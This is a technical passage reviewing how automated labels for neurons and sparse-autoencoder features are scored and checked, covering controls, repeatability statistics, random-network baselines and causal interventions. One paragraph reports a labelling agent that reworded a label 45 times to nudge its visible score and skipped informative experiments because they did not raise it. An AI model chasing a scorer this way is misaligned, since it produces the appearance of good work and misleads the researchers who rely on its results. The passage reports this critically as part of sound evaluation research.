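The Gemma result comes from only 27 runs of 12 features. The scores in the last row are correlations, and the rule works there because OpenAI's files list the five top-activating passages first. GPT-4 didn't have access to that order, so it couldn't have used it. But the result shows how much of a top-and-random score can come from knowing which passages are active, without any information about their tokens.

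Chen also found that Delphi had shown 10 of each feature's 50 activating test passages to the model that wrote the label, so those passages were not held out.

### Whether the clues affected the results

A clue does no harm if the scorers don't use it. Chen looked at runs for another 50 features and found 16 passages per scorer in which the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer. The three language models got 14, 14 and 15 of their 16 right, so they can't have been relying much on that clue.

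It is less clear whether the language models used the number of marks. They tended to do better on features where the mark-counting rule also did better, with a rank correlation of about 0.3, but some features may be easier for both methods.

Chen then checked whether the position clue changes which features get the highest scores. The test used simulation with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 49 features twice, once on Neuronpedia's passages and once on 64-token passages that Chen cut from web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere.

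Jev's average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, though the longer passages and a different mix of active and inactive ones may explain part of the drop. The features' ranking stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The result did not meet the standard Chen had set in advance for evidence that the clue reorders features. With only 49 features and one scorer, the test could have missed a moderate reordering.

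The new passages are also good evidence that a language model can use labels properly. When Chen gave each feature another feature's label, Jev's score dropped from 0.331 to 0.013. The best rule that always predicts the same position scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with the wrong ones.

The clues are more worrying for scorers trained on this kind of data. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438, 83% of that score. This second model may have learned the position of the peak, or which words tend to activate features in general.

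A fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label scores 0.97 on the same passages, though nobody has shown that published rankings of features are wrong. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's score next to every fuzzing score. To remove the clues these rules use, researchers can cut passages at random positions and choose the marks in the same way for activating and non-activating passages. Chen built and tested the random cuts but worked out the marking method only in theory.

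### Finding out why a label fails

Even a sound score doesn't explain what is wrong with a label. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures instead of one:

- **Clarity.** A language model writes passages that fit the label. Clarity is high if these activate the feature more strongly than random passages do.
- **Responsiveness.** A language model rates real passages as clearly containing the concept, partly containing it or not containing it, and the researchers drop the middle group. Responsiveness is high if passages with the concept activate the feature more strongly than passages without it.
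- **Purity.** This uses the same ratings. It is high if nearly all of the passages that activate the feature strongly contain the concept.
- **Faithfulness.** The researchers change the feature's activation and measure whether the network writes more about the concept. This concerns the feature's effect on the output, not what activates it.

Clarity and responsiveness are both |2*A* − 1|, where *A* is the inverse AUC that CoSy also uses. They therefore penalize overly narrow labels only lightly, but purity compensates because it is lower when a unit has other meanings.

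Different mistakes lower different measures, as some of the examples from Puri and colleagues show:

| Low measures | Likely problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The label leaves out something the feature needs | "Belt", for a feature that responds to the phrase "under someone's belt" |
| Purity | The feature has other meanings | A label that names only the main one |
| Clarity and purity | The feature also responds to many unrelated words | A feature that responds strongly to "each" |
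| Responsiveness and purity | The label is too broad | A label that covers much more than the feature's concept |

The "belt" label resembles the "2000 and 2001" label. Its responsiveness and purity were high, presumably because the real passages, which Puri and colleagues selected partly for their high activations, rarely mentioned ordinary belts. Its clarity was low because the language model wrote about belts without using the phrase.

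Puri and colleagues also used FADE to check labels that an earlier project had written for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were worse than average on purity and only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness. Selecting only the labels with the best simulation scores may therefore leave many that miss some of the neuron's meanings.

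Another comparison covered 1,000 random neurons and 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features, all from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The features had higher purity (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). Puri and colleagues suggest that the features have fewer meanings but are harder to describe precisely. In a single score, these differences could have cancelled out.

The clarity formula takes an absolute value, so a label gets high clarity even if the passages written from it activate the feature much *less* than random text. This is useful for neurons that signal a concept with negative values, but a researcher has to check whether the passages raised or lowered the activation.

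The ratings also contain errors. Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for most of them, and it disagreed with the larger GPT-4o on 6.6% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as not containing the concept. Those passages outnumbered the ones that clearly contained it 12 to 1, so the disagreements could number about 16,000, slightly more than the passages that both models rated as clearly containing the concept. GPT-4o mini probably put many of the disputed passages in the middle group, which doesn't count, but the rest would lower the purity of good labels.

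### Agents that revise their own labels

If a language model can test a label, it can also use the result to write a better one. OpenAI found in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing how the neuron responded. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent for vision models that can generate and edit images, look at the resulting activations and then plan another experiment.

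In 2026, *NeuronScope* applied this approach to language-model neurons with several meanings. Its agents break a neuron's activations into small components, group these into separate meanings, and revise the label for each meaning based on how the neuron responds. This is a sensible way to handle low purity, because one short label can't cover several unrelated concepts, however it is worded.

It is less clear that agents write better labels for sparse-autoencoder features. In a project for the autumn 2025 round of the research programme SPAR, Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked Delphi's labels for 50 features of Gemma-2-2B by hand and judged that 19 had failed. Seven of these did not match the range of text that activates the feature, seven described the input when the feature was about the network's next word, two were factually wrong, and three were too long or unclear.

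They then built an agent to fix these problems. It could write passages that should activate the feature, passages that should not, pairs that differ in one detail, and passages that test its current label with likely counterexamples. For example, it found that one feature responded to recorded evidence, not to the word "video" in general. They also had interpretability researchers label the same features by hand, with similar tools.

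| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Vector similarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, in one attempt | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| The agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

These are averages over 27 features. The agent did no better than Delphi, and the experts did far worse than either. One expert label described a feature as activating on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". It scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the expert labels more accurate because they cover weaker activations and exceptions. They think the scorer has trouble applying such detailed labels, and that many of the features have no clean description.

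Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish either. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, did all the scoring, and Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers give lower scores. A stronger scorer might be able to apply the detailed labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne also chose the criteria by which the expert labels were better, so it would help if other people tested those labels on new text.

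The project's agent could see its own score and worked to raise it. For one feature, it tested four hypotheses and then reworded its label 45 times without investigating further, gaining about two percentage points. It could also change a feature's activation to see the effect on the network's output, but it rarely did so because what it learned that way didn't raise the score. A simple program that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one scored higher than both the agent and Delphi.

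Like any label revised against test data, an agent's final label needs to be tested on new passages, and preferably also with a different scorer and a different kind of test. Otherwise a higher score may only mean that the agent has learned how to get high scores from that scorer.

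## Control comparisons, repeat runs and reporting

Suppose a label scores 0.80 on a test where guessing gives 0.50. If a label from an unrelated unit scores 0.78 on the same test, the original label has hardly helped. The score is also unreliable if a second run could give 0.55.

Researchers therefore need comparisons in which they know what the result should be. In a *negative control*, the score should be low, for example because the label is wrong. In a *positive control*, the researchers already know a correct label, so a good method should find it or give it a high score.

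### Negative controls

| Control | What researchers change | What a similar score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | They score each unit with another unit's label | The score hardly depends on the label |
| Random directions | They replace the unit with a random weighted sum of neurons | The unit is no more meaningful than other directions in the layer |
| Random autoencoder parts | They keep part of a sparse autoencoder at random values | Training that part added little to the score |
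| Random network | They replace the network's trained weights with random numbers | The score hardly depends on what the network learned |

Shuffling labels takes the least work of these controls, since it adds only one scoring run. In Chen's test it cut the average score almost to zero, but wrong labels don't always score that low. In PRISM, for example, other neurons' labels reached an AUROC of 0.65, so PRISM's 0.85 should be compared with that rather than with the 0.50 expected from guessing.

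Researchers can also use this control to rank labels. They score how well a unit's own label and 99 labels from other randomly chosen units describe that unit. If the unit's own label is no better than the rest, it has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first.

Swapping labels at random makes an easy test, as does using random negatives. Using labels from units that respond to similar inputs makes the test harder. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) count evidence for a description as strong only if the description distinguishes the feature from similar ones and researchers have tested it with hard negatives and counterexamples.

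Comparing a neuron with random directions shows whether the neuron is special, but it doesn't test whether its label is accurate. In BERT, random directions produced themes as often as neurons did, and a label for such a direction could still be accurate.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-network control to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each model:

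- the ordinary trained model
- the model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either with or without its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input)
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word had a different vector every time it appeared

Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 random features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing and detection. In many settings, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained one. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Only the version with noise at the input scored at about chance.

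One feature from an untrained model was active on the word "trainers", whether it meant people, training devices or running shoes. Another was active on "papers". In a model with random weights, a feature responded to "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". A random network can produce such features because it still processes the same token in much the same way each time.

So there is a good reply to the claim that these scores are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues raise it themselves: a random network may preserve real structure from its input. Text is sparse, in the sense that any given word or topic is absent from most passages. Suppose an input vector is

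x = Dz,

where z lists the strength of each component, with most entries zero, and the columns of D are the components' directions. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)z.

The same few components are active, and only their directions have changed. An autoencoder that finds them has found something real.

In small simulations, the structure also seemed to survive a network's nonlinear steps. The output of a random two-layer network looked sparser than its input, even when the input was plain noise. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or adding sparsity matters more in random language models.

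The reply seems right about the labels. "The word 'papers'" accurately describes when that feature is active, and the scores collapsed once the input had no consistent structure. But the experiment undermines the further inference that a high average score shows the network learned the concepts in the labels.

The trained and random networks did differ in how many different tokens a feature responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy,

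H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token *t*. Entropy is zero if a feature responds to a single token and rises as its activation spreads over more of them. In the trained models it rose in later layers, while in the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise. In the largest model, only the trained version had features that combined high entropy with a high label score.

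High entropy alone doesn't show that a network learned an abstract concept, because features from the noise version had it too, with labels that explained nothing. Someone who makes that claim can compare the network's high-entropy features with those of a random network, which is a much fairer test than comparing averages dominated by single words.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and restricted the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which stores a direction for each feature and uses these directions to rebuild the network's activations. They tested three restricted versions:

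- **Frozen decoder.** The directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but their cosine similarity to the starting values must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and autoencoders with 73,728 features. GPT-4o mini labelled 200 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder, using each feature's top passages. It then judged 50 active and 50 inactive passages per feature, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The table shows the results Korznikov and colleagues emphasise for one common type of autoencoder.

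| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen decoder |
| Success at editing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | Soft-frozen decoder |

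(In one place the paper gives the restricted label accuracy as 0.88.)

The near-tie on labels is less damaging than it looks. The label test depends on when features are active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen version has a fully trained encoder. Its decoder is also not very random, because a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with an unrelated direction that training favours (0.8² + 0.6² = 1).

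The frozen encoder is a better baseline for labels, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. Still, 30% of 73,728 features would be more than 20,000, which is plenty to select impressive examples from for a figure.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the three measurements other than label accuracy with three random seeds, for several layers and models. Fully trained autoencoders were also significantly better at reproducing activations in all 30 comparisons, at detecting concepts in 21 of 30 and at editing facts in 20 of 30. Label accuracy was measured only once, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.87 could be larger or smaller in another run.

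They conclude that the evaluations are inadequate, not that sparse autoencoders are useless. Papers should report the margin over the relevant random baseline, because a score of 0.90 is impressive if that baseline gets 0.60 and much less so if it gets 0.87.

### Positive controls

A classifier's output units are the easiest positive control, since their correct labels are known. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng labelled the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each label and the unit's class name, using vectors from two language models.

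| Method and candidate labels | Similarity with CLIP | Similarity with MPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection, Broden concepts | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| MILAN, free text | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| CLIP-Dissect, 20,000 common words | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| CLIP-Dissect, ImageNet class names | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The last two rows separate two possible causes of a bad label, the vocabulary and the images. When the correct name was on the list, CLIP-Dissect nearly always found it or something very close, so most of its errors with common words came from the vocabulary. The images also mattered. With 20,000 words, switching the image collection to CIFAR-100 lowered the MPNet similarity from 0.53 to 0.37.

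A positive control may need its own negative control. Network Dissection's similarity score of 0.69 is hard to interpret on its own, because the same labels score only 0.30 with MPNet. Comparing each label with a random class name would show how much similarity a wrong answer gets. Oikarinen and Weng avoided this problem on a network trained to recognise scenes by counting exact matches. CLIP-Dissect got the exact name for 58% of 267 output units and Network Dissection for 44%, using the same images and candidate concepts.

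A method that fails on output units deserves little trust on hidden ones, which are often less tidy.

Researchers can make a positive control less tidy by writing a function themselves and treating it as the unit. For example, a function could return 1 for every month except May. A method that answers "months" has found the main pattern but missed the exception. The correct description is known because the researchers wrote the function. The benchmark FIND uses synthetic functions in this way. However, the functions people write may not resemble the ones networks learn.

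Korznikov and colleagues used synthetic data to check the autoencoders themselves. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them at a time. In the more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of which were common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

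When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type, BatchTopK, matched only three of the 3,200. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its restricted versions again came close to the fully trained one. A good result on synthetic data therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on a real network, but the failures show that an autoencoder can reproduce activations well with mostly wrong features.

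### Repeating the evaluation

Even with good controls, a score may change when someone repeats the procedure. To measure this, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored autoencoder features from two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

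- **Corpus.** They took passages from the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or a collection of computer code.
- **Draw.** They made five random selections of ten passages from each feature's 100 top-activating ones.
- **Explainer.** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the label.
- **Wording.** They paraphrased each label three times.

They aimed for about 250 active features per comparison, and Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

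The main measure is the *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Variance between features reflects lasting differences in their scores, and variance within features reflects how much one feature's score changes from run to run. An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time. At 0, a feature's score in one run gives no information about its score in the next. This small example compares one run with two possible repeats:

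| | Run 1 | Reliable repeat | Unreliable repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Feature B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Feature C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ICC with run 1 | | 0.95 | −0.33 |

The average is the same in every run, so a paper that reported only averages would hide the problem. (The true ICC can't be negative in this formula, but an estimate from a sample can, and it then offers no sign of agreement.)

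van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.50 as poor and values from 0.75 as good. Each cell gives their ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| Change | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
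| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation and purity scores were not repeatable at all across draws. In five draws, one Pythia feature got almost the same label each time, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was always 0.65. Since the label hardly changed, the variation in the simulation score must have come mainly from the passages.

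The study also divided the variance in scores among its four changes and the type of autoencoder. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance according to the main text, but 50% (confidence interval 46 to 54%) according to the detailed results, where the type of autoencoder accounts for only 2%. The shares for all the factors add up to about 100%, so they seem to leave out differences between individual features. Still, if two papers each use one draw and report different simulation scores for their autoencoders, the draws could easily explain the difference.

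### Are the draws really random?

The five draws differed more than would be expected by chance. On Pythia, their average simulation scores were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. Averages over more than 200 features should differ by just a few hundredths if only the random selection changes. Apertus had nearly the same pattern (0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13), so a coincidence is very unlikely. Something else probably changed between the draws and affected most features at once.

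A shift like this lowers the ICC even if the features keep their order, but it can't fully explain the low ICC. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that removing the shift would raise the ICC for simulation only to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus.

The rankings support this, because a common shift leaves them unchanged. Two random lists of ten from 250 features share 0.4 features on average. van der Ben and colleagues divided the overlap they observed by the overlap expected from chance:

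| Overlap of top-10 lists across draws, relative to chance | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Detection | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Fuzzing | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Purity | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Someone who used simulation to pick the ten "most interpretable" features would therefore pick almost entirely different ones after a new draw. Even with fuzzing, the lists shared only two or three of their ten features.

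Some of this instability comes from how the study set up its tests. Detection used up to ten active passages and ten inactive ones with yes-or-no answers, so a typical score could move only in steps of 0.05. Many features must have tied, which makes a top-10 list partly arbitrary. Fuzzing scores averaged only about 0.51 to 0.57, close to guessing, so repeat runs had little signal to reproduce. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, and their version may well be more reliable than this study's.

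### What stayed stable, and what a new corpus changes

Simulation and detection scores barely changed when labels were paraphrased, which suggests that they depend on a label's meaning more than its exact words. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored those paraphrases, which could have made the scores look too stable. But when GPT-4o mini wrote them for Pythia, the ICC was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection, while the ICC for purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46. Detection scores also stayed largely stable when the explainer changed.

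Average scores were fairly stable in most comparisons other than those between draws. For example, Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four corpora.

Scores for individual features varied widely between corpora, but this isn't necessarily an error. A feature may represent one thing in encyclopedia articles and another in code. BERT's neuron 221, for example, had different top themes in different collections. One Pythia feature was labeled as bacteria and infection on the Pile and as computer viruses on code. Its simulation score was high both times (0.87 and 0.79), so it may represent a broader idea of infection.

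This explanation works less well for the Pile and C4, which both contain a lot of general web text. van der Ben and colleagues report that the top-10 lists by simulation score overlapped no more than expected by chance for this pair too. Their corpora were small, with 10,000 passages of 32 tokens. Of the 258 Pythia features that activated at least once on the Pile, only 143 had ten activating passages, so many labels and scores must have rested on very few examples.

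The study is also limited because it used one scorer and one layer per model, and measured whether scores are repeatable, not whether they are correct. A test that counted the words in a label would give the same score every time, but it would not measure how well the label describes the neuron.

### Trying many labels

When a method such as CLIP-Dissect picks the highest-scoring of 20,000 words, chance raises the top score. If a label has nothing to do with a unit, its correlation with the unit on *n* images varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. The highest correlation among 20,000 such labels will be about four standard deviations above zero.

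| Images | Typical size of one unrelated label's correlation | Best of 20,000 unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

With 100 images, a meaningless unit could therefore get a label that seems better than most published labels for hidden units. The table assumes that the labels are independent, but many words have related meanings, which reduces the effect. A few extreme activations can increase it.

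Searching over many units has the same effect, as Korznikov and colleagues warn.

Scoring the chosen label on held-out inputs removes this inflation. If there isn't enough data for that, researchers can shuffle the unit's activations among the images, repeat the whole search and record the best score. After 1,000 shuffles, they can check whether the real best score exceeds at least 95% of the shuffled ones. This method accounts for related labels. A cruder method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of labels. For 20,000 labels, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0000025.

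When researchers test many units, they may accept a few mistakes as long as most of the labels they keep are right. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position *i*, that satisfies

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ *i* · *q* / *m*.

It accepts that result and all the smaller ones. With *q* = 0.05, at most about 5% of accepted results should be false on average, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, apply this procedure within each task when they select features. They select features using 7,063 prompts and measure what those features do on a separate 1,755.

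A less obvious form of multiple testing is to check the score after every few passages and stop when it looks good. Ordinary p-values assume the researcher fixed the sample size in advance. *Anytime-valid* tests let the researcher stop at any time.

One such test works like a series of bets. Suppose a scorer sees passages that are equally likely to activate the neuron or not, so that with a useless label it is right half the time. The researcher starts with 1 point and multiplies the total by 1.6 after each right answer and by 0.4 after each wrong one. For a useless label, the average multiplier is (1.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 1, so the total doesn't grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. Seven right answers in a row from the start would take the total past 20, since 1.6⁷ is about 27.

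This suits agents that keep testing and rewording their labels, but the points needed for each label still rise with the number of labels tried. An agent that tries 45 wordings would need 20 × 45 = 900 points for any one of them, or 15 right answers in a row.

### What to report

van der Ben and colleagues recommend a stability check before anyone compares scores between papers. Researchers repeat the evaluation, preferably with new draws because these are cheap and often cause the most trouble. They should be cautious if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the top lists overlap less than twice as much as chance would predict.

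Their minimum checklist has five entries:

- **Corpus:** its name, size and type of text
- **Sampling:** the number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them
- **Draws:** the number of independent draws, with a stated limitation if there was only one
- **Explainer:** the name and version of the model that wrote the labels
- **Stability:** the ICC, the overlap between top lists, or both

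To interpret the score itself, a reader also needs:

- **Scorer:** the name and version of the model that tested the labels
- **Controls:** the scores of shuffled labels and of any random baseline that the claim depends on
- **Search:** the number of labels and units tried, and whether the final score comes from new inputs

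## Testing whether the network uses the concept

A label can score well on new inputs, far above its controls, even if the unit's activation has no effect on later layers. Researchers therefore say that a unit *encodes* a concept if someone can read the concept from its activation, and that the network *uses* the concept if its output depends on that activation in the way the concept would suggest. To test for use, researchers need an *intervention*, which means changing the activation and observing the effect on the output.

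### The sentiment neuron

A well-known neuron shows how easily the two are confused. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict text one byte at a time. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A cutoff on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, while a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

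Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested that conclusion by retraining the classifier without the neuron as an input. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on IMDB and SST, a collection of single sentences from film reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |
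| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 91.46% |

Although the neuron encodes sentiment, deleting it made almost no difference, so the other units must hold most of the same information. On SST, 100 randomly chosen neurons usually did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

Both experiments concern a separate classifier that reads the model's activations, so they can't show whether the language model itself uses the neuron. Radford and colleagues tested this by holding the neuron at +1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews. Most of the samples they printed match the chosen sentiment, though one "negative" review begins "Great little item". They gave no success rate and no comparison with other units. The samples are decent evidence that the neuron influences what the model writes, but they give little idea of how strongly or reliably.

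### Ways to change an activation

| Intervention | New activation | What a change in the output suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | The network needs the unit's usual activation |
| Mean ablation | The unit's average over many inputs | The network depends on how the unit varies |
| Resampling | The unit's value on an unrelated input | The same, but with a value the unit really takes |
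| Amplification | A multiple of the usual value, or a fixed high value | The unit can push the output in some direction |
| Interchange intervention, or patching | The unit's value on a chosen input | The unit carries what differs between the two inputs |

Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, combined ablation with amplification for ten neurons in the image part of CLIP, multiplying each neuron's activation by 0 and then by 2. The causal score was based on how far the network's final vector moved, relative to its length. All ten neurons had a selectivity score of about 1.00, so selectivity could not distinguish them. But a large movement doesn't show that the change is related to the neuron's label.

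Zero ablation can be misleading even when the output changes in the expected way. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested the small language model Qwen3-0.6B on the capitals of countries, with two options per question. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This result alone does not show that the 12 neurons store capitals.

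Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with their activations from other questions about capitals, and the model's preference hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question: they were about 2.5 in magnitude and typically differed from their average by 0.12. The model depended on that constant signal, but there was no sign that it carried information about a particular capital. A comparison with random neurons would not have shown this.

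Ablation can also understate a unit's importance, because other units may partly make up for the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair*. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied it in four language models that judged statements true or false. They first found one or two neurons per model that supported the right verdict, and then measured how other neurons' contributions changed as they weakened that signal. For most of the neurons and other directions they tested, the contribution was close to a straight line:

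E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the main neurons have their normal values, 0 when they no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they have the values of the opposite statement. The constant "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on them. If γ is negative, the unit partly offsets the main neurons' signal, and the offset shrinks as that signal weakens. In Gemma-2-9B, the contribution of one such neuron went from −2.1 (against the right verdict) to +3.9 (in favor of it) as the researchers pushed λ down past −1. Ablating only the main neurons would therefore lower the output by less than the loss of their signal alone would.

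### "The year after Y is"

Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to test GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They explain the method with the prompt "The year after Y is", which a model should complete with Y + 1. To test a neuron labelled "years", a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the model on the source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
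2. Run it on the base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

In general, the claim is that for every base input *b* and source input *s*,

output(*b*, with the neuron's value from *s*) = output(*s*).

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs for which this holds. The model has to solve the task perfectly without any intervention, so that a failure can't be due to the model's own mistakes.

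The experiments used two tasks for each of six concepts, with 256 pairs of prompts per task. These are some of the tasks:

| Concept in the label | Share of all labels | Example, with the expected answer in italics |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (*3.2* |
| Verbs | 9% | They play piano every day, so I believe last night they also *played* |
| Locations | 4% | The capital of Canada is *Ottawa* |
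| Names of people | 1% | Alice didn't come because *she* |

Together with time expressions and plurals, these concepts cover about 80,000 labels, or 27% of the neurons. Since one neuron may carry only part of a concept, Huang and colleagues also intervened on groups of neurons. They ranked the neurons in three ways and replaced the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to 100%.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Labels about numbers did better than random, but far worse than the third ranking, which chose neurons that were highly active on the concept's tokens and less active on other tokens. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in that ranking accounted for 80% of the causal effect, but that 20% was still nearly 1,300 of the layer's 6,400 neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which intervening on a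 single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

The success of the correlation ranking shows that the interventions could detect an effect, and that neurons which really follow a concept tend to matter as a group. So the labels probably failed partly because they were inaccurate, as Huang and colleagues had already found in their tests on sets of strings. The comparison somewhat favours correlation, though, because correlation was measured on the test inputs, while GPT-4 had written its labels from other text.

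### What the failure refutes

One reply is that the labels were never meant to describe causal effects. When OpenAI released them, it wrote that its method explains a neuron's behaviour in terms of the input text, "without saying anything about its downstream effects". On this view, a label is correct if it predicts when the neuron is active, even if deleting the neuron changes nothing.

The reply is right about what the labels mean. Oikarinen and colleagues make the distinction precise by splitting the network at the unit's layer. An input-based label describes how the input determines the unit's activation, and an output-based label describes how the activation, together with the rest of the layer, determines the output. These are different functions, so the same label can be accurate for one and wrong for the other. The researchers think an ideal explanation would cover both, possibly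 with a separate label for each.

The test can also miss some uses of a correctly labelled neuron. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on every year and 0 on everything else. The label "years" is then perfect, but swapping the activations for 2000 and 2023 changes nothing, even if the network uses the neuron, for example to decide that the next word should be a number. According to their appendix, Huang and colleagues filled both prompts of each pair with strings that fit the label, so their experiments would have missed this kind of use. Replacing the activation for a year with the activation for "college" would be more likely to reveal it.

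The experiments do refute a claim many people would like to rely on, that these labels show where the network stores a concept it uses. Huang and colleagues point out that someone who used the labels to choose which neurons to edit would do about as well choosing at random. They consider success on even one task strong evidence that a network uses a concept, but each failure only lowers confidence, because a different task might have worked.

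Later experiments show that single neurons can have large effects. Yavuz tested questions that take two steps, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. The model answered "Paris", and Yavuz then set some of its neurons to the values they had for the first step alone, where the answer is "France". Changing 12 neurons this way made three small models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases overall. In eight of those cases, changing one neuron was enough. Changing random groups of 12 neurons never had this effect.

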